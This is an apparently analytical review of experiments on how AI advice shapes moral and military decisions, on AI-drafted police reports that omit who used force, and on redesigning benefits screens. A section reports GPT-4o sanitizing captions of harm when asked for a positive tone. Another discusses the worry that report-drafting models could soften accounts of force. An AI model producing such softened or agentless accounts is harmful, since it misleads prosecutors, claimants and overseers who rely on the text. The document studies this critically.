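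Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, used a simulated drone mission and reminded participants that mistakes could kill children. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight images, one at a time for 0.65 seconds each, marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to recall which symbol it had. A robot gave its opinion, participants answered again, and then they chose whether to fire a missile. Participants didn't know that the robot's opinions were random.

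| | Experiment 1 (135 people) | Experiment 2 (423 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Changed it when the robot agreed | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| Went against their first identification in deciding whether to fire, when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |

In the first experiment, participants' initial identifications were right 72.1 per cent of the time. After the robot disagreed, their accuracy was 53.8 per cent, slightly better than guessing.

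The second experiment also varied how participants received the advice. One machine spoke to them, using phrases such as "I don't agree", while an identical-looking machine only displayed its verdict in a text box. Participants changed 68.9 per cent of their identifications when the spoken advice contradicted them and 65.1 per cent when the displayed verdict did. The difference was statistically reliable but small, so the bare verdict had nearly as much influence as the spoken advice. However, the spoken phrases contained no reasons, so the experiment tested the effect of conversation more than the effect of argument.

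The stakes were moral, but the task also tested memory. Participants were unsure of what they had seen, and in the second experiment they rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. Those who gave in had been less confident beforehand than those who held firm (about 49 against 66 on a 100-point scale in the first experiment). Giving in was therefore closer to automation bias than to a change of moral view. The Australian Army Research Centre describes experiments from 2024 in which AI image recognition made no significant difference to decisions about whether to shoot. Those scenes were simple, and participants trusted what they saw. A bare verdict may therefore influence people most when they can't check the facts themselves.

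### The same verdict with and without reasons

In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026) compared bare verdicts with verdicts that came with reasons. They adapted the psychologist Solomon Asch's conformity experiments of the 1950s, in which people often repeated an obviously wrong answer after hearing everyone else in the room give it. In the adaptation, 165 people in Russia considered 18 dilemmas similar to the trolley problem. On 12 of these, most participants first heard an answer that contradicted what people in Russia would normally think.

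One group heard a synthesized voice give a bare verdict. Another heard the voice add one or two sentences of justification, such as "From the perspective of harm minimization, option B preserves more lives". A third group joined a video call with six actors who all gave the same answer, and a control group heard nobody else's answers. Participants believed the voice came from a real AI, but an assistant was playing recordings.

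| Source of the answer | Average distance from the "predicted" answer |
|---|---|
| AI, verdict only | 1.56 |
| AI, verdict with reasons | 1.23 |
| Six people | 1.12 |

A smaller distance means more conformity. Giving reasons made a large difference (0.80 standard deviations), and the gap between the AI with reasons and the six people was not statistically significant. Venerina and colleagues conclude that an AI giving reasons can influence moral judgments about as much as a human majority.

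That conclusion is too strong for groups of about 41 people. The difference between the AI with reasons and the human majority was 0.106, with a standard error of 0.150, so the true difference could plausibly be from about −0.2 to 0.4. For comparison, adding reasons to the AI's verdict changed the score by about 0.3, so the study can't rule out that the human majority was considerably more persuasive.

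A more basic problem is that the score is not clearly defined. Venerina and colleagues write that they derived the "predicted" answers from the control group, but they also wrote the AI's and the actors' answers to contradict that group. If "predicted" means the control group's answers, a small distance would show that participants had ignored the advice, which would reverse the result. The researchers' interpretation makes sense only if they measured the distance from the answers that participants heard, and the interviews fit that reading. The researchers also give no score for the control group, so it is uncertain whether the bare verdict influenced anyone.

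Participants spoke each answer aloud and also entered one on a private form. In the group with six actors, 56 per cent of the spoken answers differed markedly from the written ones, compared with 2.6 per cent in the group that heard an AI give reasons and 0.8 per cent in the group that heard an AI give none. Many people evidently went along with the human majority in public while privately disagreeing. The close match between spoken and written answers in the AI groups suggests that people who adopted the AI's view meant it. Venerina and colleagues suggest that such a change may last, but they did not question participants again later.

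Mood worsened slightly during the task in every group, and ratings of mental effort did not differ between the three groups that heard answers. The researchers had expected disagreement to show up as strain, but it did not. If reasons did change people's moral judgments, the change apparently did not make them uncomfortable.

The interviews suggest two ways the reasons could have worked. One participant had considered an act "categorically wrong" until the AI pointed out that everyone involved was in the same position, and so responded to the reason itself. Another trusted the source, assuming that the system had moral norms "uploaded into him". In the verdict-only group, by contrast, people called the AI a "soulless machine" or supposed that its training was incomplete. The added sentences gave a reason, but they also made the message longer, more philosophical and more expert in tone. No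 group heard a justification that sounded philosophical but was empty.

### Advice in both directions

A fluent explanation doesn't always persuade. In a doctoral dissertation, Wolff gave people advice with explanations on nine dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save others. Advice to respect a moral rule reliably led more people to do so, but advice to save the greater number had little effect. Whether the advice came from an AI or a person made no meaningful difference. If the explanations were equally well written, fluency alone would not explain why one kind of advice worked better. Participants seem to have accepted some reasons more readily than others.

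Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, gave each of 62 American military cadets opposing advice about an imaginary war. The cadets first trained for three months with an assistant, which was a humanoid robot for 41 of them and a person for 21. They then chose among five options in the war. Sacrificing all the soldiers to save all the civilians would kill about 6 million people, the reverse would kill about 4 million, and the other three options were compromises between the two. Each cadet made a first decision, received a written recommendation to minimize total deaths, and decided again. The assistant then recommended minimizing civilian deaths instead, and the cadet made a final decision.

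After the first recommendation, 30 of the 62 cadets changed their answer. The shares were almost identical for the robot (49 per cent) and the human (48 per cent). After the opposite recommendation, 28 of those 30 changed again. By the end, about a third of all 62 cadets had become more protective of civilians than at the start, and only one had become less protective.

The cadets' written explanations suggest that they did more than agree with whoever had spoken last. Many who refused to sacrifice civilians argued that soldiers had "signed up to fight", and one adopted a compromise because killing only civilians "would make me a monster". Fewer than 8 per cent of the explanations amounted to just following the assistant. One cadet wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer", and another wrote of the human adviser, "He's an idiot". But people don't always know what influenced them, as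 the 80 per cent in the ChatGPT experiment show.

Every cadet received the recommendations in the same order, and no group answered three times without advice. The final move towards protecting civilians could therefore reflect the cadets' values or just the most recent message. Giving half the cadets the recommendations in reverse order would help separate these explanations.

### How responsible people feel

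In *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025) asked 36 cadets and officers at the Royal Military Academy in Brussels to act as drone operators. In the difficult scenarios, an attack would eliminate enemies but probably harm civilians or infrastructure, while holding back could endanger allied troops. Participants had either 15 or 4 seconds to decide, and made some decisions alone and others after an AI recommendation. After seeing the outcome, they rated how responsible they felt from −100 to 100.

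Participants' average rating of their own responsibility was 75.2 without the AI and 69.1 with it. The shorter time limit also lowered the average, from 73.3 to 70.8. These differences are statistically reliable, but 6 points is small on a 200-point scale, and participants still felt very responsible when they had advice. They attacked in 60 per cent of the difficult scenarios, and the researchers report no effect of the AI or the time limit on how often they attacked. The overall attack rate could hide some influence, because the effects of advice to attack in one scenario and to hold back in another would cancel out.

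An experiment by the same group, *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025), addresses this problem by giving cadets an aggressive AI in one block of trials, a cautious AI in another and no AI in a third. The AI's advice influenced their decisions in the morally difficult scenarios, and they felt less responsible with either AI than without one. Operators may therefore feel less responsible for showing mercy as well as for causing harm. An indirect measure of their sense of agency, the feeling of causing what happens, rose in the difficult scenarios, so responsibility ratings evidently don't capture everything about how closely people connect themselves to an act.

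In the delivery-drone experiment by Faas and colleagues, participants given only one option felt less responsible than the others, although they could still refuse it. They refused in 22 of about 700 decisions. Refusing would usually have been a mistake, since the option was safe in every emergency except the last. Participants with one option also decided faster and more accurately, while those with two or four did no better than those with six. Participants did not hold the developer noticeably more responsible when the system restricted their choices.

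The loan-team studies by Nyilasy and colleagues seem to point the other way, because people accepted more responsibility when their partner was an AI. In the three studies where participants imagined themselves on the team, they gave themselves these shares of the responsibility, out of 100:

| Study | With an AI partner | With a human partner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (discriminatory lending) | 47.8 | 40.8 |
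| 3 (loans that clients could not afford) | 58.9 | 48.5 |
| 4 (discriminatory lending) | 55.6 | 45.3 |

The second study was about somebody else's mistake and found a similar effect for a serious harm (falsified finances) and a minor one (wrong file numbers). Participants' belief that the AI had little autonomy accounted for less than half of the difference (5.3 of 12.2 points). In the fourth study, participants' opinion of the AI's mental abilities did not account for the effect.

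The military and banking results are compatible because the studies used different comparisons. Salatino and colleagues compared working with an AI to deciding alone, while Nyilasy and colleagues compared it to working with a colleague. A colleague can take more of the blame than an AI can. An officer could therefore feel slightly less responsible with AI advice than when deciding alone, but still more responsible than after consulting a colleague.

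People may also seek out an AI because it makes them feel less responsible. *Strategic delegation of moral decisions to AI* describes an experiment in which participants divided money with a recipient and could involve an AI in the transfer. Those who involved it gave significantly less, and those who attributed more responsibility to the AI were more likely to involve it. But participants chose whether to involve the AI, so some may have used it because they had already decided to keep more.

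None of these studies compared a bare recommendation with a reasoned one, so we know little about how reasons affect people's sense of responsibility. In the interviews by Venerina and colleagues, a participant who had heard the AI's reasons said that "the authorship was mine". Together with participants' denials of influence in the ChatGPT experiment, this suggests that a reasoned verdict may change people's decision while leaving them feeling that it was entirely their own, whereas a bare verdict may make them feel slightly less responsible.

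### Advice that depends on the question

A language model's advice can depend on wording. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, compared models' answers to moral dilemmas with people's. An earlier version, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, lists the models as GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3, and describes a first study with 22 dilemmas and a representative sample of 285 Americans. The models usually recommended doing nothing over taking action, a preference psychologists call omission bias, and did so more often than people did.

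In a second study, with 490 people, Cheung and colleagues found that all the models except GPT-4o also tended to answer "no", whatever "no" meant in practice. People did not have this tendency. Suppose the benefits officer asks, "Should I cut this payment?", and a colleague asks about the same file, "Should I leave this payment as it is?" A model with a strong tendency to answer "no" would advise the officer not to cut the payment and the colleague not to leave it as it is. Either answer could come with persuasive reasons. If the office's software sends the question automatically, whoever wrote the template has partly determined the advice, probably without realizing it.

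Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' moral judgments were highly sensitive to changes as minor as relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)". They argue that this makes earlier conclusions about models' moral preferences unreliable.

It is less clear how far this applies to current models. *The Bias is in the Details* (2025) tested 45 models for cognitive biases in general and found answers consistent with a bias in 17.8 to 57.3 per cent of decisions. Larger models and more specific prompts reduced the biases, so newer models may well do better. *OMIT the Action* (2026), published in October, examines omission bias in models from several companies and ways to reduce it, so researchers still consider the problem worth solving. It also criticizes the study by Cheung and colleagues for using only 13 paired scenarios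 and few families of models. The evidence for the tendency to answer "no" comes from models released by 2024, and GPT-4o already lacked it. The strongest models of late 2026 may not share it either, but an office can easily check by asking its own model both versions of each question.

The check would need repeating after every update. According to *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, ChatGPT's advice on two famous dilemmas shifted towards saving the greater number from one version to the next. An office that approved a model in March could be getting different moral advice by June, even if it asked the same questions.

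### Good reasons and fluent ones

Following a model's reasons is not in itself a failure of conscience. Suppose the officer is about to approve the cut, but then reads in the model's explanation that the claimant was in hospital on the day of her appointment, and rejects the cut. The officer's conscience has worked well, because the officer responded to a fact that matters. Ignoring that fact because a machine pointed it out would be worse.

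Following a bare verdict is harder to defend on a moral question than on a factual one. People reasonably rely on weather forecasts that they don't understand, because anyone can compare past forecasts with the weather. Moral verdicts seldom have a record like that, and an officer who can only tell a claimant that the system recommended cutting their benefits can't explain or correct the decision. However, people often take a wise friend's advice without a full explanation, and a new officer who followed an adviser whose decisions usually survived appeal might treat claimants more fairly than one who trusted a first impression.

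Reasons also carry a risk, because they can provide what Bandura calls moral justification. A language model can write an argument for almost any decision in seconds, including one an officer already finds convenient. The ChatGPT experiment used arguments for opposite answers to the same question, and each shifted its readers' judgments toward the answer it supported.

Someone who would accept whichever argument they were shown is not a reliable judge. But when both sides have a serious case, an argument for one side should move a reasonable person at least a little. The problem is then mainly that the advice is one-sided, and a system set to disagree with the operator might help.

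To separate good reasons from fluent ones, an experiment would have to vary the content and the style of the advice independently. All the operators would receive the same complete file, including a letter from the hospital, so the advice would tell them nothing that the file did not. Each would then see the verdict "do not cut the payment" with one of four explanations:

| | Polished | Clumsy |
|---|---|---|
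| Relevant | "The claimant was in hospital that day, so her absence was not a choice." | "missed appt, hospital same day (letter p3), so not her choice" |
| Empty | "A balanced view of fairness and sustainability favours leaving the payment unchanged." | "fairness, sustainability etc, on balance leave payment" |

Two more groups would see only the verdict or no advice at all. Let *f* be the share of operators who follow the advice. The effect of content is

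*f*(relevant) − *f*(empty),

averaged over both styles, and the effect of style is

*f*(polished) − *f*(clumsy),

averaged over both kinds of content. Suppose that 70 per cent follow the relevant polished explanation, 60 per cent the relevant clumsy one, 55 per cent the empty polished one and 35 per cent the empty clumsy one. The effect of content is then 65 − 45 = 20 percentage points, and the effect of style is 62.5 − 47.5 = 15. These operators would be responding to reasons, but almost as much to good prose. If only content mattered, the effect of style would be close to zero.

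Half of the files should come with the wrong verdict. In those, the advice would recommend the cut despite the hospital letter, and the relevant explanation would give a true but weaker reason, such as an earlier warning about attendance. Operators who weigh reasons should follow this advice much less often than the correct advice, while those who only want a respectable reason for approving would follow both.

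The experiment would need far more people than the AI-conformity study had. It would need about 390 on each side of the comparison, or roughly 780 across the four explanations, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 50 to 60 per cent in the share who follow the advice. The participants would ideally be working benefits officers.

The researchers could also remove the advice from the screen and then ask the officers what the claimant stood to lose, how responsible they felt, and what the best argument against their decision was. A week later, the officers could decide a similar case without help. Officers who had understood the point about the hospital should be more likely to notice a comparable fact in the new file than those who had merely found the paragraph convincing.

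## Police reports drafted by AI and sentences that hide who acted

A benefits officer sees the model's reasons before making a decision, whereas police officers use language models afterwards, to draft reports of incidents they took part in. Prosecutors and supervisors who were not there may then rely on a report to decide whether to charge the suspect or question the officer's conduct. The wording could therefore influence both the officer who signs the draft and the people who act on it. When a report describes force, an important part of the wording is whether its sentences name the person who used it.

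### One killing, four sentences

A writer can describe the same event in at least four ways.

| Form | Sentence | What it leaves unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Active | "A police officer killed a man." | Nothing about who did what |
| Passive, actor named | "A man was killed by a police officer." | Nothing, though the officer comes last |
| Passive, no actor | "A man was killed." | Who killed him |
| Noun phrase | "There was an officer-involved shooting." | Who fired, and whether anyone died |

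The last two are agentless sentences, which report an act without naming the person who did it. The noun phrase mentions an officer, but an officer could be "involved" by firing, getting hit or standing nearby. A fifth form, "A man died", doesn't even indicate that anyone killed him.

In 2021, Los Angeles police shot and killed a suspect and a 14-year-old girl who was in a dressing room behind him. The department tweeted that "an OIS occurred", meaning an officer-involved shooting, and that the girl "was struck by gunfire". It also wrote that one of the officer's rounds had gone through the wall, so a careful reader could work out who had killed her. Sentences that don't name who acted are often true but incomplete. They can also be the most honest choice when the writer doesn't know who acted.

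### Police killings on television news

In *Officer-Involved*, Moreno-Medina, Ouss and colleagues (2025) used software to classify 466,636 sentences from American television news between 2013 and 2019. The sentences described 5,759 killings by police and 7,943 gun homicides by civilians. For the civilian homicides, they kept only stories that named a suspect, so that journalists could have named an actor in these cases too.

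| Form | Killings by police | Killings by civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Passive, with or without the actor | 22% | 17% |
| Passive with no actor | 16% | 15% |
| "Died" | 12% | 11% |
| Noun phrase | 4% | 3% |
| Any of these | 36% | 29% |

(A sentence can count in more than one row.) After adjustment for the victim's age, sex and race, the TV station and other differences, the gap was 7 percentage points overall and 12 points in the first sentence of a story. The gap was also wider when nobody had reported that the victim was armed (13 points) than when somebody had (6 points).

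The pattern is consistent, but much of the gap in the table comes from passive sentences that still mention the police. "Died" or a passive with no actor appeared in 27 per cent of the sentences about police killings and 25 per cent of the rest.

Moreno-Medina and colleagues compared six police departments' statements about shootings with later news coverage and found that less direct statements tended to precede less direct coverage. Journalists may have copied the police's wording, but some incidents may also have been confusing to everyone who described them.

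### What readers concluded

In March 2022 the same researchers showed 2,402 American adults a short news story about a real police killing, with the names removed. Everyone read about the same event in one of four wordings, and half of the stories added that the man "was reportedly armed". The headlines were:

- "A police officer killed a 52-year-old man on Friday night";
- the same sentence in the passive, with the officer still named;
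- a version in which the man "was killed in an officer-involved shooting";
- a version in which he "died in an officer-involved shooting".

The two agentless versions together reduced the share of participants who held the officer morally responsible by 9 percentage points, from roughly 69 to 60 per cent. Support for a penalty from the police department fell by 7 per cent in relative terms, and support for a legal penalty by 8 per cent. Participants also divided an imaginary $100 donation between a group for police reform and one for officers' well-being, and gave the reform group about 4 per cent less. The passive version that named the officer had no significant effect on any judgment about the officer.

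Stating that the man was armed also reduced the share who held the officer responsible by 9 points, so an agentless story influenced that judgment as much as a fact that bears directly on whether the shooting was justified. But the weapon had a much larger effect on support for penalties, reducing it by about a fifth.

The agentless stories all contained the phrase "officer-involved shooting", so the experiment can't separate the effect of the missing actor from that of police jargon. The results suggest that the gap in news coverage has a modest effect on average. After adjustment, agentless first sentences were 7 points more common for police killings. If each of these extra sentences had the full 9-point effect, they would lower the share of viewers who blame the officer by about 0.6 points on average. The effect on someone who reads a single agentless report would be larger.

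At the end, participants retold the story in their own words, and assistants coded about half of the answers. The percentages below come from the published differences between the groups.

| Wording of the story | Wrote that an officer shot or killed the man | Used the active voice |
|---|---|---|
| Active | 92% | 73% |
| Passive, officer named | 91% | 59% |
| "Was killed in an officer-involved shooting" | 90% | 46% |
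| "Died in an officer-involved shooting" | 76% | 38% |

Some readers of the "died" version seem to have been unsure what had happened, so part of its effect probably comes from missing information. Readers of the "was killed" version knew who had fired about as often as those who read the active one. Moreno-Medina and colleagues infer that the passive wording changed how people reacted to the facts, which would fit the distance explanation. However, the participants retold the story after answering questions about the officer's responsibility, and they may have learned from those questions who was responsible for the death. More indirect wording also made people think the story portrayed the officer less negatively, so they may have taken the wording as a hint about the writer's opinion.

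The last column matters for police reports because people tended to repeat the grammar they had read. An officer who reads a draft that doesn't say who acted might leave this out too when testifying months later, although the experiment tested memory only after a few minutes.

### How a recording becomes a report

Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, sells a program called Draft One that drafts police reports from body camera audio. Police in Fresno, California, use it (KVPR, 2025). A small but growing number of Michigan departments use AI to help write reports, according to ABC 10 News' *Police departments are turning to AI for help writing up their reports* (2026).

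Axon staff and academic co-authors describe a system of this kind, without calling it Draft One, in *Auto-Drafting Police Reports from Noisy ASR Outputs* (Kulkarni, Yang and colleagues, 2025). It works as follows:

1. Speech recognition software transcribes the recording.
2. The officer enters details such as the type of incident and the seriousness of the charge. The language model doesn't receive these, so that the draft will reflect only the transcript.
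3. The model writes the draft and puts the marker INSERT wherever it needs information that the transcript lacks.
4. The officer edits every marked passage, because the program won't continue otherwise, and can change the rest.
5. The officer signs with their full name and submits the report.

The second step is a sensible protection against loaded labels. If the model were given the officer's choice of "felony", it might describe an ambiguous conversation more harshly.

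Outsiders know little about the wording these systems produce. In the best available comparison, which is Axon's own, 24 experts rated 113 pairs of reports without knowing which report in each pair an officer had written with the system's help. The assisted reports scored higher for terminology (4.20 against 3.97) and coherence (4.05 against 3.75), while scores were almost identical for neutrality (4.13 against 4.12) and objectivity. This is some evidence against the fear that AI makes police reports more slanted. But nobody counted agentless sentences such as "The man was taken to the ground", which raters could easily judge neutral because they accuse nobody.

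Because these tools draft from sound alone, there is particular reason to check their reports for sentences that hide who acted. Suppose a body camera records an officer shouting "Stop resisting", a thud, and a man crying out about his arm. The transcript doesn't show who pushed whom. A model that avoids unsupported claims could insert a marker where the officer must describe the force, or it could write that the man "was taken to the ground", which is safe and fluent but doesn't say who did it. The marker would make the report more explicit than many that officers write alone. How often models do either is unknown.

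Transcripts can also attribute words to the wrong person. Mustafa and Husain (2026), in *From Weapons to Events*, tested systems that analyse both sound and video on 27 British police recordings totalling 118 minutes. The leading system attributed 27.7 per cent of utterances to the wrong speaker, and 13.6 per cent of the events it listed had no support in the recording. Police have not used this system, and the recordings came mostly from news outlets, so they include many unusually serious incidents. Still, a report that attributed an officer's threat to the suspect would be worse than one that left out the speaker.

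An officer who reads in an AI-drafted report that a man "was taken to the ground" may find nothing to correct, because the sentence is true, though it leaves out who did it. Other errors are easier to catch. Cushing, Maass and Masnick's *draft one*, a collection of Techdirt posts, mentions an AI-written report in Utah in which a police officer turned into a frog, an error any officer would notice.

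Agentless wording may also be comfortable for the officer, because accepting a draft that omits who acted spares them from typing "I pushed him and he hit his head." In the delegation experiments by Köbis and colleagues, people cheated far more when they could set a dial instead of describing the cheating. Applying this result to police reports is an inference, and an officer who feels justified may prefer to state plainly what happened.

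### The companies' interests

In *Another Problem With AI-Assisted Police Reports*, written for the American Civil Liberties Union, Stanley (2026) points out that companies that sell these systems may have their own reasons to favour certain wording. Axon sells Tasers as well as Draft One, the software that may describe their use. "A Taser was deployed" and "The officer shocked him with a Taser three times" would give very different impressions of the product. The public doesn't know what instructions Draft One's language model receives or how Axon has adapted the model.

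Stanley's main precedent is Vigilant Solutions, a licence-plate reader company now owned by Motorola. Its training slides recommended that police avoid mentioning the devices in their reports where possible. Motorola now also sells a report-writing tool. Stanley doubts that any company is slanting its drafts yet, but warns that companies have the motive and opportunity to do so. Even an innocent instruction, such as "use a professional tone", might produce more sentences that don't say who acted, though none of these sources tests that.

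### California's law on AI-written reports

California's governor signed Senate Bill 524 on 10 October 2025. It became California's *Penal Code section 13663*, which was in force in August 2026. Under this law:

- the report must name every AI program used and state prominently that AI wrote it fully or in part;
- the officer must sign to confirm that they reviewed the report and that its facts are true and correct;
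- the agency must keep the AI's first draft for as long as it keeps the report;
- the agency must also record who used the AI and which video or audio they used.

Senator Jesse Arreguín, who wrote the bill, argued that what goes into a police report "can influence whether or not the state takes away someone's freedom". The disclosure alone would do little about sentences that omit who acted. Like the warnings about COMPAS scores, it is a general caution that doesn't identify which sentences to doubt. The signature has a similar weakness, because an officer can truthfully confirm that a man "was taken to the ground" without identifying who took him there.

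Keeping the first draft is more useful. The digital rights group EFF, which supported the bill, argues that it will let judges, defence lawyers and auditors see which parts came from the computer and which from the officer. If the draft reads "Officer Diaz pushed the man" and the final report reads "The man fell", comparing them would show that the officer removed the actor. If both versions read "The man fell", the softening probably began with the model, or with what the audio captured. But the law doesn't require agencies to keep the versions in between, and it doesn't restrict wording.

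*MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives* (Grigg, 2026) reports that in November 2026 prosecutors at the Maricopa County Attorney's Office in Arizona also warned police agencies about AI in written reports. Grigg describes an email about disclosure.

### Captions that leave out the harm

*Algorithmic Harms Associated with Generative Model-Augmented Recommendation Systems* (2025), by Herlihy, Xi and colleagues at Pinterest, provides direct evidence from a very different setting that a language model can soften what it describes. The researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to write brief captions for six images, first with no further instruction and then with a request to use "a positive, uplifting tone" where possible.

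| Ordinary caption | Caption with the positive instruction |
|---|---|
| Discarded bottles, used syringes and scattered trash | An invitation to join a movement for a cleaner, greener planet |
| Cars underwater in a flooded street | Community spirit in the face of nature's power |
| A forest fire lighting up the night sky | Firefighters and communities restoring the beauty of the forests |
| A person who looks thoughtful or stressed | "Taking a moment to breathe and reflect" |

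Herlihy and colleagues call this sanitization. It happens when an instruction or training pushes a model towards pleasant language that doesn't suit the material. They point out that it can result from an attempt to prevent harm, and that safety filters may miss it. A filter that reads only the caption about a greener planet would find nothing to flag, because the problem is apparent only when the caption is compared with the picture.

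The sixth image was a wartime poster with the words "Colored man is no slacker". Both captions described a couple and some soldiers but didn't mention the text. A model can therefore leave out something important even when it isn't instructed to be positive.

The researchers chose these six examples to illustrate a problem, and they don't report how many images they tried or how often sanitization occurred. GPT-4o is also an old model by the standards of late 2026. The captions leave out syringes and floodwater, whereas an agentless sentence in a police report can describe an injury in full and still leave out the person who caused it. A sanitized report might leave out both the injury and the person, for example by turning "Officer Diaz broke the man's arm" into "The situation was resolved".

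### The untested step

The argument that AI drafts could weaken accountability for police violence has three steps: models write accounts of force that soften it or omit who used it, officers leave that wording in, and prosecutors or supervisors judge the force more leniently as a result. The captions show that a model can soften a description, but they don't establish that report-writing tools do so. None of the evidence here directly shows that officers leave such wording in. In the news experiment, ordinary readers judged an officer more leniently after a story that doesn't say who acted, though prosecutors and supervisors may respond differently. There may not yet be a study that tests all three steps together.

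Prosecutors might react differently from the public. They read many police reports, know what "officer-involved shooting" means, and can ask for the video. They may also be so used to the phrase that they no longer ask who fired. A supervisor who has written such reports for twenty years may consider sentences that omit who acted to be correct professional style.

California's first drafts could provide the evidence for the first two steps. For incidents where video shows an officer using force, researchers could count how often that officer is named in the AI draft, the signed report and comparable reports that officers wrote without AI. The reports written without AI are essential because police used agentless sentences long before they had language models, so a draft that names the officer half the time might be an improvement.

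Testing the last step requires an experiment. Prosecutors would read the same case file with either an active or an agentless account of the force, and half of each group would also watch the video. They would then decide whether to refer the officer for investigation and write down who did what. If the wording affected the decisions of only those who had not seen the video, it probably worked by leaving out information. If it affected decisions both with and without the video, and prosecutors in both conditions could name the officer correctly, distance or a hint from the writer would be a more likely explanation.

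Researchers would need about 440 prosecutors for each wording to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect as large as the 9-point drop in the news experiment. They would need more prosecutors to test whether the video changes the effect. They would also need access to the drafts, which the California law requires agencies to keep but does not require them to publish.

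## Rewriting the screen so that the harm stays visible

The obvious remedy for wording that hides a harm, or the person who causes it, is to state both plainly, but this may not change what operators do. None of the experiments described so far gave working officials a complete decision screen in two wordings, so the remedy still needs to be tested.

### The benefits screen in plain words

Suppose that "optimise support package", the action recommended in case 4471, stops the claimant's payment altogether, and that the confidence of 0.82 is the program's estimate of the probability that she missed an appointment without a good reason. A plainer screen might read:

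> The claimant missed one appointment, on 3 March. Page 3 of her file is a hospital letter from that day, which the program did not read.
>
> If you stop her payment, she will lose £640 a month from 1 April. If you continue it and she had no good reason, the office will pay out £640 a month that it should have withheld.
>
> The program recommends stopping the payment. About 18 of every 100 such recommendations are wrong.
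>
> You make the decision, and your name will be on the letter to her.
>
> [Stop payment] [Continue payment] [Ask her for an explanation]

Renaming the act "Stop payment" may have little effect by itself, because the term is plain but not condemning, and in the experiments on torture only the condemning word stood out. The line about the hospital letter would probably matter most, although it is more an added fact than a change in wording. The third button may matter too, because the original screen gave an officer with doubts no other button to press.

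The screen includes the sentence about the office's money because describing only the claimant's loss could lead officers to give that loss too much weight. The count of violent patients may have had a similar effect in the case of Mr Jones.

The screen leaves out the claimant's name. Names may have made Webber's students more reluctant to kill woodlice, but a person's name can also reveal their sex or ethnic background and lead to discrimination. An office that wants to use names should test them separately.

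### What "18 in 100" assumes

The error rate on the new screen is correct only if the program is calibrated, which means that its recommendations are right as often as its scores imply. Of all the cases that score 0.82, 82 per cent should turn out to be people who had no good reason. For every score *s*,

P(recommendation is right | score = *s*) = *s*.

If the program flags 500 people in a month, all with a score of 0.82, the expected number of wrong flags is

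500 × (1 − 0.82) = 90.

The result is the same if the scores vary but average 0.82. If officers approve every flag, about 90 people a month wrongly lose their payments, or 1,080 a year. The monthly number would vary by chance, mostly between about 73 and 107. An officer who handles one case at a time never sees these totals, so it might be worth showing them to managers as well.

To check calibration, the office would have to investigate a random sample of past flags. If only 140 of 200 flags with scores near 0.82 were correct, the true rate would be about 70 per cent, and some 150 people a month would be at risk instead of 90. The sample would have to include people who never complained, because an office that counted only successful appeals as errors would treat everyone who was too ill or discouraged to appeal as correctly flagged.

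A program can also be calibrated overall and still be unfair to a particular group. Suppose that 400 of the 500 flagged people are in good health and 100 have a long-term illness. If the program is right about 352 of the healthy people (88 per cent) and 58 of the ill ones (58 per cent), it is right in 410 of the 500 cases, or 82 per cent. Yet a flag on someone with a long-term illness has a 42 per cent chance of being wrong, compared with 12 per cent for someone in good health. An officer who relied on "18 in 100" would therefore underestimate the risk of error for ill people and overestimate it for healthy ones.

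Even an accurate error rate gives only the chance that a flag is wrong before anyone reads the file. Once the officer has seen a letter showing that the claimant was in hospital, the chance that this flag is wrong is far higher than 18 in 100.

Some evidence supports stating the error rate instead of the success rate. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, asked people to classify tissue samples from fictitious patients with the help of an AI that made systematic mistakes. They told 64 participants that the AI was wrong 20 per cent of the time, 52 that it was right 80 per cent of the time, and another 59 nothing about its accuracy. Stating the error rate did more than stating the success rate to stop people following wrong suggestions. It also made them less likely to repeat the AI's mistakes when they later worked alone.

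In a second experiment, a general warning that AI can be mistaken or biased also reduced the bias people picked up. This is more encouraging than the evidence on the *Loomis* cautions. But in a third experiment, people who had the AI's help and saw the warning still made more errors than people who worked without the AI. Vicente and Matute also cite earlier work by Kim and Song, who found no difference between "20 per cent wrong" and "80 per cent right" in another kind of task.

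### Deciding before seeing the advice

The office could also hide the recommendation until the officer has made a provisional decision. This is a cognitive forcing function, a feature that interrupts quick judgment to make people think. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), the idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation, which use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" for this purpose.

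Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three forcing functions on 199 people recruited online. For each pictured meal, participants had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly in 75 per cent of the meals. Some participants saw its advice immediately, while others had to decide first, click a button to see the advice, or wait 30 seconds for it. The table covers only the meals the AI got wrong.

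| | Chose the right ingredient | Followed the AI's wrong choice |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | – |
| Advice shown immediately | 8% | 64% |
| Advice with a forcing function | 27% | 48% |

The forcing functions clearly helped on these meals, though people without an AI still did much better. Across all the meals, participants with forcing functions chose the right ingredient about as often as those who saw the advice immediately (57 and 56 per cent), and both groups did better than people without the AI (42 per cent). The forcing-function percentages combine all three designs, which did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first is better than waiting or clicking.

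Later results from professionals in a more relevant setting are less favourable. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, November 2026) reports an experiment with 48 physicians, more than a third of them final-year students. The participants listened to 40 heart recordings and classified each as normal or abnormal. Half saw the AI's answer first, and the other half gave their own answer first and could then revise it. The AI's accuracy fell from 90 per cent in the first ten recordings to 60, 50 and finally zero.

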